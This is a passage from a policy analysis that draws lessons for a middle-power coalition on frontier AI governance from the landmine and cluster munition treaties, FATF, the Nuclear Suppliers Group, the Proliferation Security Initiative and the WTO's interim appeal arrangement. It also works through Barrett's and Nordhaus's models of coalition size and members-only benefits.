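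In July and August 2006, Israel fired some four million submunitions, the small explosives inside cluster weapons, into southern Lebanon. As many as a million were left unexploded, according to UN figures in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*. Campaign groups working there quickly documented the injuries, which made it harder for governments to argue that existing law was sufficient.

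The CCW held its next review conference that November. Several members asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States and Russia were among the countries that had repeatedly blocked such talks. The conference agreed only to hold a meeting of experts. On the last day, 17 November, Norway announced that it would start a process outside the CCW.

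Norway invited states that had shown they were willing to develop a binding agreement, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012). In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to concluding one by the end of 2008. Norway also added a line to the declaration encouraging further work "in all relevant fora". This helped countries such as Germany, which was drafting its own proposal for the CCW and did not want to choose between the two processes.

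The core group wrote the text and sent out a draft before each conference. Regional meetings from Phnom Penh to Mexico City helped raise attendance from 67 states in Lima in May 2007 to 138 in Vienna that December. In Wellington in February 2008, the organisers left their draft unchanged and collected all proposed amendments in a separate document. To take part in the final conference in Dublin, states had to subscribe to a declaration that made the draft the basis for negotiation. All 107 participants adopted the convention there by acclamation on 30 May 2008.

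| | Ottawa Process | Oslo Process |
|---|---|---|
| First call | 5 October 1996, by Canada | 17 November 2006, by Norway |
| Core group | Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland | Austria, Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Peru |
| Drafting | Austria | The core group |
| Condition for a full part in the final talks | Support for the Brussels Declaration | Support for the Wellington Declaration |
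| Decision | Two-thirds majority if consensus failed | Adopted by acclamation |
| First signatories | 122 (121 in one account) | 94, on 3 and 4 December 2008 |
| From call to signature | 14 months | Just over 24 months |
| From call to entry into force | About 29 months | About 44 months |
| Major military powers outside | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States |

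Norway's initiative also put pressure on the CCW, the forum it had left. In November 2007, the CCW's members agreed on a mandate to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions. An observer at one of the sessions that followed was unimpressed, telling the blog Disarmament Insight that "the treadmill is turning, but the hamster is dead".

### What the treaties changed

The clearest results concern the members' own weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 current members report having none. Mines Action Canada reports that 42 members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million submunitions. Nobody has confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a member since 2008. Compliance with the landmine treaty is less complete,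 since Greece and Ukraine still hold mines long after their deadlines for destroying them. Most of these figures come from organisations that campaigned for the treaties, but those organisations also publish members' failures to comply.

Any effect on countries that never joined is harder to show. More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including four outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Support for the annual UN resolution on the treaty rose from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in 2024, according to ICBL-CMC. Supporters would say that the treaty made landmines less acceptable even among non-members.

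The American record supports this only in part. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, four years before Axworthy's call, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. ICBL-CMC took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 and removed it again in 2022, as successive administrations changed the policy. In late 2024, Washington announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine. A norm may have made landmines politically awkward for American presidents, but it did not prevent these reversals.

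Casualty figures do not settle the matter either, because they could rise even if every member obeyed the treaty. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty. The total includes people hurt by old munitions, and refugees returning to contaminated land in Syria pushed it up, as The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) explains. Homemade mines laid by armed groups caused many more of the casualties.

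The limits of a ban are clearer with cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users in the year to mid-2026, and none of them is party to the convention. Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026).

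People therefore disagree about how much credit the treaties deserve. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, says the rules against landmines have saved countless lives. During the Ottawa talks, the ICRC cited the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which most states obeyed even though two major powers had voted against it. But the states that joined were often those that could most easily do without the weapon, and some might have given it up anyway. The treaty probably explains much of the destruction of stockpiles, because without a deadline a government has little reason to spend money destroying usable weapons. It deserves less credit for the end of production in countries that never accepted its terms.

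Leaving the CCW also had a diplomatic drawback. Egypt and Iran still object that states negotiated the landmine treaty outside the UN. They and several other non-members say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but have special security needs. A coalition that writes its own rules should expect some outsiders to cite the choice of forum as a reason not to join.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

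No member left the landmine treaty in the 26 years after it entered into force. Then, on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing because "the security situation in our region has fundamentally deteriorated". Finland followed two weeks later.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the three Baltic states had left by the end of December, Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

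Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, on 6 March 2025, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its extensive use of mines there largely explain the withdrawals, but the military case was less clear than the ministers suggested. Latvia's armed forces had advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and their commander said more modern weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country did not need to leave. When Finland's prime minister announced the plan to withdraw, he said his country was "not currently facing an immediate military threat" and wanted more options for the future. Less than six months earlier, Finland had joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty.

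Poland and Finland are now acting on their decisions to leave the landmine treaty. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, The National reports. A withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines.

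The treaty has survived so far. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, and at least 22 members expressed concern about the withdrawals. One of them, Norway, has stayed in even though it also borders Russia. A threatening neighbour makes withdrawal more likely but not inevitable.

Several of the five departing states signed the September 2026 call on frontier AI, including Finland, which launched it with Norway while the two disagreed about landmines. The withdrawals show that a government can support a rule for years and then drop it quickly when its security seems to be at stake, though they do not show that Finland is insincere about AI.

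### What carries over to frontier AI

The negotiating method is the easiest part to copy. A coalition could set a date, ask one government or a small group for a draft, and let only states that accept the aim decide on the text. Under these rules, American officials could attend and argue for changes, as they did in Oslo in 1997, but could not weaken the result. If the coalition adopted Norway's position on other forums, its members could keep working through the UN and the AI summits.

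The method works only if a government can accept or reject the aim in one sentence. "Never use anti-personnel mines" was clear enough that Austria drafted a treaty from it within weeks. The September call sets no capability threshold, so governments would need to agree on one, or choose one practice to prohibit, before an entry condition like the Brussels Declaration could work.

A more serious difference is that the landmine treaty's members owned the weapons they gave up. When Mozambique's neighbours stop laying mines, people in the region are safer, whatever the United States does. Most members of a middle-power coalition have no frontier model to give up, and a failure or an attack elsewhere can affect them within minutes. A promise by Finland and Kenya not to build a dangerous model would do little to protect their citizens if a company in California built one.

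Compliance with an AI treaty would also be harder to check. Governments can count mines in a warehouse, and campaigners can interview survivors and photograph fragments. Even so, the Ottawa negotiators argued for months about verification and settled mainly for yearly reports and the possibility of fact-finding missions. An AI model is a set of files that a company can copy or alter, and its dangerous abilities may appear only in careful tests. Outside groups could not monitor an AI treaty as the landmine campaign does unless developers gave them access or a government required developers to do so.

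Landmines were of limited use to many of the armies that renounced them, yet five governments still left the Ottawa treaty when they decided that the weapon might be useful after all. Governments already want frontier AI for economic growth, science and defence, so members of a broad AI ban would face pressure to leave from the first day. A narrow ban has better prospects. The Ottawa negotiators excluded anti-vehicle mines, which made it easier for armies to accept the loss of one weapon. An AI coalition might similarly prohibit one dangerous practice, such as releasing a model above an agreed threshold without independent evaluation, and leave ordinary uses alone.

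Both treaties also came after years of visible civilian injuries, whereas many of the worst harms feared from AI have not yet happened. Maslen and Herby saw this as a weakness of the Ottawa Process and asked whether civilians always had to die in appalling numbers before governments acted. They took some hope from the then-recent agreement to ban blinding laser weapons in advance. The timing of that ban is closer to the AI case, though blinding lasers offered the public none of the benefits people expect from AI.

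The landmine and cluster munition bans show that states can change their own conduct without the major powers, and can keep to a rule for decades as long as they can do without what it prohibits. The bans give outsiders little reason to comply beyond reputation, which has not stopped Russia or Myanmar from using these weapons. A coalition mainly concerned with what companies in other countries build may find more useful precedents in groups such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and has made it costly for outsiders to ignore them.

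## Small groups whose rules others came to follow

A coalition that wants to influence outsiders needs more than a promise among its members. Four small groups have influenced outsiders to different degrees: the Financial Action Task Force (FATF); the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls exports of nuclear equipment; the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose participating states stop shipments of weapons materials; and a group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members that kept appeals in trade disputes going after the United States disabled the appeals body. None of the four needed a new treaty, and each started with fewer than 20 participants.

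### The Financial Action Task Force

Criminals launder money by moving it through several countries until the authorities lose track of it, so one country with lax banks can undo the work of police in neighbouring countries. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, responded by creating the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit on 14 July 1989 (FATF, 2019). Its first 16 members were the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*.

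FATF published 40 recommendations in 1990. They set out which acts a country should make crimes, what banks must find out about their customers, and when banks must report a suspicious payment. The recommendations are not a treaty, so governments have to write them into their own laws. FATF then checks the results through peer reviews called mutual evaluations, in which officials from other countries study a country's laws, visit it and publish a graded report.

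FATF can publicly list countries that do badly. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under closer monitoring, and the "black list" is for those that FATF considers a serious danger to the financial system. Banks do much of the enforcement. According to a summary on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, financial institutions move business away from blacklisted countries, which leads companies and politicians there to press their governments for new laws.

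There is reasonable evidence that this works. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. However, passing a law is easier than convicting people under it, and a government may do only the minimum needed to get off the list.

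FATF had 37 members by 2018, according to BaFin's *Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (2018), and the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force* now gives 40. Non-members take part through regional groups, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards. Most of these jurisdictions therefore have little say over rules that can make their banks lose a lot of business. Enforcement is also uneven. FATF's reviewers criticised the United States in 2016 for letting people form companies without telling the authorities who really owned them, but the country has never been on the grey list. Some governments have used the rules on terrorist financing as an excuse to restrict charities.

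### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Countries that sold nuclear technology realised they had been undercutting one another, since a supplier that insisted on strict conditions could lose the sale to one that didn't. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Because the group was separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could include France, an important supplier that had not joined the treaty.

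The group published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to sell listed items only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives, protected them from theft and accepted international inspections. They also agreed to be cautious about selling equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, the two routes to bomb material. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

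The group then stopped meeting until 1991, when inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment had gone into Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 1992, members added a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. They also began to require inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, not just those using the imported equipment. The group now has 48 members.

The effect of the guidelines is hard to separate from other pressures. France agreed in the 1970s to sell plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan and completed neither sale, but direct American pressure probably mattered more than the guidelines. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa once resisted such controls and later joined the group after political changes at home. The guidelines failed most clearly to stop the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which supplied Libya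 and others with enrichment technology, partly through companies in Malaysia and Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates was a member, which shows how new suppliers outside an export group can weaken it.

The group decides by consensus, and India's case shows that a powerful member can still win an exception and that objectors can block a new member. In 2008, the United States persuaded the members to exempt India from the rule on inspections, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected but eventually gave way. India applied for membership in 2016, and China has led the opposition that keeps it out. China has itself sold reactors to Pakistan, claiming that a deal made before it joined the group in 2004 allows this. Many developing countries see the group as a cartel that keeps technology from them and makes exceptions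 for its friends.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002, a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States had to let the cargo go because no law prohibited the sale. In May 2003, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, and 11 states agreed on a short statement of principles in September.

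Participants say they will search suspicious ships and aircraft in their own territory, consider letting others board ships that fly their flag, and share intelligence. They act under existing laws. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget, and officials liked to call it an activity rather than an organisation. Most of its regular work is joint exercises and meetings of experts from about 20 states. The United States has also signed separate boarding agreements with countries where many shipowners register their vessels, including Panama and Liberia.

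More than 100 states have endorsed the principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative, though endorsement requires little of them. The best-known success came in October 2003, when German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China* and found enrichment equipment bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, but it had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months, and officials have disagreed about whether the search depended on the initiative. Governments keep most interceptions secret, so outsiders can't count them. The evidence that the initiative changed states' behaviour is weaker than the evidence for FATF. China and India have stayed out, and China has questioned whether some interceptions would be legal.

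### The WTO's interim appeal arrangement

The WTO case differs from the others because a group of states kept appeals going after a large member had stopped them. When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts decides the case. The losing government could once appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body, whose rulings were binding.

The United States objected that the Appellate Body took too long and created obligations that governments had never accepted. It blocked a reappointment in 2016 under President Obama and later blocked all appointments, leaving the body unable to hear cases after 10 December 2019. Governments kept the right to appeal, so a government that lost could stop the case by filing an appeal that nobody could hear. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". *Institutional innovation in response to backlash* (Pelc, 2024) counts 18 such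 appeals, eight of them by the United States.

Ministers announced plans for an alternative at Davos in January 2020. Sixteen participants, including the European Union, China, Brazil and Canada, signed the founding statement of the Multiparty Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces in a document of the same name.

#### How an appeal works

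The founders used a part of the WTO rules that almost nobody had needed before. Article 25 of the WTO's agreement on disputes lets two governments settle a case by arbitration if both consent, and it makes the result binding. Every WTO member had already accepted Article 25, so the founders needed neither a vote of the whole organisation nor ratification at home. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, sets out the procedure:

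1. Within 60 days of the WTO establishing a panel, the two governments sign an agreement to use arbitration for any appeal.
2. The panel hears the case as usual and gives both sides its report. Until ten days before the report goes to all WTO members, either side can have the panel suspend its work.
3. Either side then has 20 days to appeal, and the other has five more days to file an appeal of its own.
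4. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, hold a hearing and issue their award within 90 days of the appeal.
5. The award binds both sides without a vote, and the WTO's normal rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

The agreement that two governments sign in step 1 is legally binding, but their earlier promise to sign it is only political. A member could join the MPIA, lose a case and still appeal into the void, and Pelc notes that no one would have formal grounds to challenge that appeal. As of 2023, members had kept the promise, signing an agreement on time in all eight of their disputes that had reached a panel.

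The founders also tried to meet some of the American complaints. They dropped a clause that would have given awards something like the force of precedent. The arbitrators can limit the length of submissions and should rule only on issues necessary to settle the case. The first appeal took 74 days, whereas the last 20 appeals filed with the Appellate Body took 360 days on average. The award was 39 pages, about a third of the average for recent Appellate Body reports. These measures did not satisfy the United States, which called the arrangement an "ersatz Appellate Body" and objected to the WTO paying for it. But it did not push its objection hard in the budget committee, so the WTO still pays the arbitrators and provides staff.

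#### Who has joined

The MPIA had 19 participants when it took effect in spring 2020, according to Zhou's *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*. Japan hesitated for three years and joined in 2023. Britain followed in June 2025, citing "no immediate prospect of the impasse being resolved" in its trade strategy, which is quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). Vietnam joined that October, and Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova joined in early 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* puts the total at 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade. Those 62 include the EU and each of its 27 states separately; counting them as one participant gives 35.

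Pelc looked at 132 countries to see why some joined in 2020 and others did not. Countries were more likely to join if other members had imposed many harmful trade measures on them, which gave them cases to bring. Countries that had imposed many such measures themselves did not seem less likely to join. How closely a country voted with the United States at the UN made no clear difference either, so the founders were probably doing more than making a political gesture. Of the countries still outside, Japan was the most likely to join according to the model, followed by South Korea. South Korea is still not a member, although it supported the original announcement.

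#### Two appeals in six years

The arbitrators had decided only two appeals by March 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In the first, the EU challenged Colombia's extra duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The arbitrators largely agreed with the EU in December 2022, and Colombia said it would comply. Nearly three years later, another panel was still examining whether Colombia had complied, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Some MPIA Updates* (2025).

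The other appeal concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in foreign courts. In July 2025, the arbitrators reversed key parts of the panel's reasoning and found China's policy inconsistent with WTO rules on intellectual property, according to JD Supra's *EU v China*. Chinese courts may already have become reluctant to issue such orders after the EU complained in 2022, according to anecdotal evidence cited in Rouse's *Chinese SEP practices under WTO challenge*. But they went on setting worldwide licence fees for patents by other means. The EU has challenged that too, and the WTO set up a panel in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel*. China seems to have given up one legal tool but kept pursuing the same aim, which is a risk for any agreement that bans a narrowly defined practice.

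WTO head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of success because members have mainly promised to settle disputes without blocking them. Pauwelyn makes a similar point about two early cases, in which Australia and Canada settled a dispute over wine and Costa Rica accepted a ruling on Mexican avocados without appealing. The MPIA may have helped, since neither Canada nor Costa Rica could count on blocking a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. But WTO members overall have settled more disputes since 2019, so some of these cases might have ended the same way without the MPIA. *No Small Fry*, a sceptical article on the frozen fries case, finds too little evidence to say whether the MPIA will preserve the right to appeal.

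Pelc provides broader evidence by comparing how pairs of countries treated each other between 2008 and 2022. When both were MPIA members, each imposed roughly 0.65 to 0.9 fewer harmful trade measures on the other per year. The average for all pairs was 1.3 measures. Members also took more steps to open trade with each other. There was no reduction in harmful measures in 2020, but there was a substantial one by 2022. This is encouraging, but three years is a short period that includes the pandemic, and the countries that chose to join may already have been on better terms.

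#### What it cannot do about non-members

The MPIA gives its members no new power over a country that stays outside. In June 2026, the WTO set up a panel on China's complaint about Indian tariffs and solar subsidies, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*. India is not an MPIA member, so if it lost, it could still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. Nobody can force an outsider to accept arbitration, though it can agree to arbitration for a single case, as Türkiye did in a dispute with the EU over medicines.

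The EU has tried to add pressure through a 2021 regulation that lets it retaliate against a country that appeals a case into the void and refuses arbitration. Pelc believes such retaliation would break WTO rules. The EU's position is also awkward because it appealed into the void itself in August 2020, in a case Russia had brought against it.

The arrangement has not brought back the Appellate Body either. At the same June meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 130 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the 98th attempt, and the United States refused again. Law360 has since reported the hundredth refusal in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the body to remain inactive for years in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*.

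Some non-members object to the arrangement itself. South Africa, for example, told the WTO that it would fragment the organisation. Syam (2026), in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance*, worries that the patent award could encourage challenges to public-interest measures if later cases rely on it. An award binds only the two governments in the dispute, but its reasoning could affect countries that never agreed to the arbitration.

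European governments had less success with another workaround. After the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, they set up INSTEX, a payment channel for trade with Iran that avoided the dollar. By most accounts it failed, largely because European banks feared American retaliation. Unlike the MPIA, which needed only governments and arbitrators, INSTEX also needed private companies that had business to lose in the United States. An AI coalition that relies on companies to share models or refuse customers could face the same difficulty.

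### Which kinds of force an AI coalition could have

| Group | Participants at the start and now | What gave it force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | 16 in 1989; 40 | Market access: banks avoid listed countries | Most countries that follow the rules have no vote on them |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 in 1975; 48 | Control of supply: buyers had few other sellers | Consensus, and new suppliers outside the group |
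| Proliferation Security Initiative | 11 in 2003; more than 100 | Operational cooperation: states search ships and share intelligence | Results are mostly secret and participation is voluntary |
| WTO interim appeal arrangement | 16 at the founding statement in 2020; 35, counting the EU as one | Mutual consent: members accept binding appeals | No power over non-members |

An AI coalition can obtain mutual consent most easily. Members could agree to recognise one another's model tests, or let neutral experts settle disagreements about the results. If a large state leaves the network of AI safety institutes, the remaining members could follow the example of the WTO arrangement and carry on with the methods they already share. It would help to agree on this in advance, because the trade ministers were able to build on a rule that everyone had accepted 25 years earlier. Consent alone would have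 little effect on a developer in a country that stays out.

Operational cooperation is also realistic for a small group. Governments could name contacts who are available day and night, warn one another about incidents and practise their response together. In the case of the *So San*, the navies could find the missiles but had no legal right to keep them, so members should check what their laws let them do about a dangerous system in a data centre on their territory before they need to act. Stopping the transfer of a model would be much harder than searching a ship, because a model can cross a border as a file.

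A coalition can control supply only if it includes nearly everyone who sells something that developers need. The nuclear group could start with seven members because they included both superpowers and most of the main exporters. A few states outside the United States and China are important to the supply of advanced chips, but a wider coalition will have more members with nothing to withhold. The states that supply chips might do better to coordinate in a smaller group.

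Market access could matter more in the long run if the members' combined market is large enough for developers to care about. A coalition could publish the results of independent evaluations so that public buyers, insurers and banks could avoid models that had failed or that nobody had been allowed to test. FATF's history suggests that a coalition should be patient. FATF issued its recommendations in 1990 and reviewed its own members before it began naming uncooperative countries in 2000. An AI coalition that judged outsiders before testing its own members' systems would have much less credibility.

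The United States helped to found FATF, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Proliferation Security Initiative, the three groups with real influence over outsiders. The WTO arrangement works without the United States but cannot make it accept a ruling. A middle-power coalition can therefore copy the methods of all four groups more easily than it can match their influence. It could begin with testing and incident response, which need only its members' consent, and add conditions on market access once it has a standard that companies and other governments trust.

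## Choosing the members

The founders of a coalition have to decide how many countries to invite and on what grounds. A large group covers more of the problem but is harder to hold together. The best-known case for starting small is the writer Moisés Naím's 2009 article in *Foreign Policy* magazine.

### Few or many

In *Minilateralism*, Naím proposed that governments stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite the fewest countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. He was reacting to the failures of large negotiations, which had produced little since governments agreed to create the World Trade Organization in 1994 and to extend the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. He called the size of this smaller group the "magic number". It was about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, and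 about a dozen for African poverty, counting the main donors and the countries most in need. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word "minilateralism" in 1992 and Naím with making it popular.

Naím chose countries for their influence over a problem, regardless of their views on it or on one another. His group for nuclear proliferation had 21 members, including every country with nuclear weapons, whether or not it was a recognised nuclear power. A like-minded coalition instead chooses countries because they already agree. Its members will find it easier to write a text, but they may have little influence over the problem it addresses.

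For frontier AI, the two methods produce very different lists. A group chosen for weight would start with the United States and China, and perhaps add the few countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry. A group chosen for its views looks more like the signatories of the September 2026 call. *Capability club*, a commentary for the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, names seven possible members of a middle-power AI club: the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. From that list, only Australia, Canada and the European Commission signed the September call when it came out.

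A coalition also has to decide what its members should be like-minded about. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out that the September signatories include democracies such as Australia and non-democracies such as the United Arab Emirates. Their common ground is concern about frontier AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said at Chatham House that autumn that he wanted like-minded countries to build and govern "secure, democratic technology", which would presumably mean a shorter list of members. Another problem, according to ECFR, is that most middle powers care more about innovation than regulation. It cites Japan's AI law and India's light-touch approach, and concludes that a club should start by developing AI together and leave governance for later.

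Founders should decide which view members must share before they draw up a list. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong in the group if that view is about testing dangerous models, but they may not if it is about democratic control of technology. Excluding them would leave the coalition without two countries that have money and technical staff.

### Why a small group holds together

Large agreements are hard to sustain mainly because of free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' efforts without contributing. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, shows how it works with very little mathematics in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). He starts from the fact that no higher authority can make a state join a treaty, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing. Each member must do better by staying than by leaving, and the members must be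 willing to carry out any threat they make against a state that leaves.

Suppose each of 20 equal states can make one contribution to a shared good, such as safer AI. A contribution takes 3.5 from the state that makes it and gives each of the 20 states, including the contributor, a benefit of 1. A state that contributes alone therefore loses 2.5, although the 20 states together gain 16.5. If *k* states contribute, each contributor ends up with *k* − 3.5 and each outsider with *k*.

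| States contributing | Result for each member | Result for each outsider | Total for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 66 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 82.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | – | 330 |

A coalition of four members is stable because it needs all of them. If one state left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they would stop, which makes their threat to do so believable. Every state would then get nothing, including the one that left, which had been getting 0.5.

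A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 4 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member. A group of five would not last either, because a member that left would go from 1.5 to 4 while the other four carried on without it. The same is true of a group of 20. A state that leaves gets 19 instead of 16.5, and the remaining 19 would not want to give up their own gains to punish it.

The stable agreement therefore has four members and produces a total of 66, a fifth of the 330 that full cooperation would bring. Each of the 16 outsiders gets 4, compared with 0.5 for each member. A government that joins such a group should expect critics at home to ask why it is making sacrifices for countries that stayed out.

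In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of a contribution's cost to the benefit it brings each state. Changing the cost in the example leads to his least encouraging result.

| Cost of a contribution | Stable members | Total with that group | Total with all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 37 | 370 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 66 | 330 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 105 | 210 |
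| 18.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 30 |

Nearly every state joins when there is almost nothing to gain, but only two take part when cooperation would be most valuable. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that a text requires little of them, which could explain why 87 countries signed the New Delhi declaration.

Barrett assumes that every state keeps the promises it signs, so the problem in his results is the states that never sign. Negotiators on AI worry a good deal, with reason, about catching members that cheat, but even perfect inspections would not bring in the fifth state.

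The model is much simpler than real diplomacy. Barrett notes that actual countries differ in size and interests, and states also join agreements for the sake of reputation or alliances, which the model leaves out. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, modelled members that cooperate only partially and found that a small coalition can grow large over time. They describe a choice between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

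### A benefit for members only

A fifth state stays out because it would lose 3.5 by joining and gain only 1. This net loss of 2.5 is the same however many members there already are. If the coalition can give each member a benefit worth more than 2.5 that outsiders cannot have, every outsider gains by joining.

With a members-only benefit of 3, for example, a fifth member would get 4.5 (1.5 from the shared good and 3 from the benefit), compared with 4 if it stayed outside. Once all 20 states have joined, each gets 19.5, and a state that left would get 19. A penalty of 3 on outsiders would change the decision in the same way, and would cost nothing once everybody had joined because there would be nobody left to penalise.

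In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus applied this logic to carbon emissions. He imagined a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. In one example, joining would have left the United States $8.2 billion worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club put a 4% tariff on outsiders.

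The club needed a higher tariff when it required more of its members. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every country in, because cutting emissions that far was so expensive that most preferred to pay the tariff. With few members, the tariff also applied to less trade and hurt outsiders less. An AI coalition that wants strict rules would likewise need to offer a larger benefit. If the benefit were weak, strict rules could leave it with fewer members and less influence than modest rules would.

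Experience with real treaties also supports the idea. Barrett attributes the near-universal membership of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, partly to its restrictions on trade with non-members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty, and when Nordhaus put its original members into his model, the coalition collapsed in every simulation.

A coalition cannot easily reserve safety itself for its members, because if it persuades a developer to fix a dangerous model, people in every country are safer. It can more easily reserve access to shared computers, early warnings about incidents or a place on a list of trusted suppliers, though withholding a warning would be hard to defend if lives were at stake.

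The value of a benefit may also grow with the number of members, especially if the benefit is access to their markets. Suppose it is worth 0.25 per existing member. A coalition of four could then offer a newcomer only 1, which is too little. The offer would exceed 2.5 only once there were more than ten members. The founders would therefore need to recruit about a dozen states together, perhaps by agreeing that nobody's obligations start until enough have signed.

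### Where the arithmetic misleads

In Barrett's example, each contribution adds the same benefit, so four contributions out of 20 bring a fifth of the possible gain, no matter who makes them. Carbon emissions work roughly like this, but some dangers from AI do not. If one careless developer can harm everyone, the risk depends heavily on whoever takes the fewest precautions.

Suppose each of the 20 states has one developer, and that a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster in a given year while a careful one has none. If all 20 are careless, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 88%. If four of them, a fifth of the total, become careful, the chance falls only to about 81%. Even if 19 are careful, it is still 10%.

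This also changes the incentives, in one way for the better. In Barrett's model, the last state to join has as much reason to stay out as the fifth. When everyone's safety depends on the weakest precautions, the last careless state can remove the remaining danger to itself by joining, which may well be worth the effort if it believes in the danger. The early members have a harder decision, because they must take full precautions and get very little protection in return.

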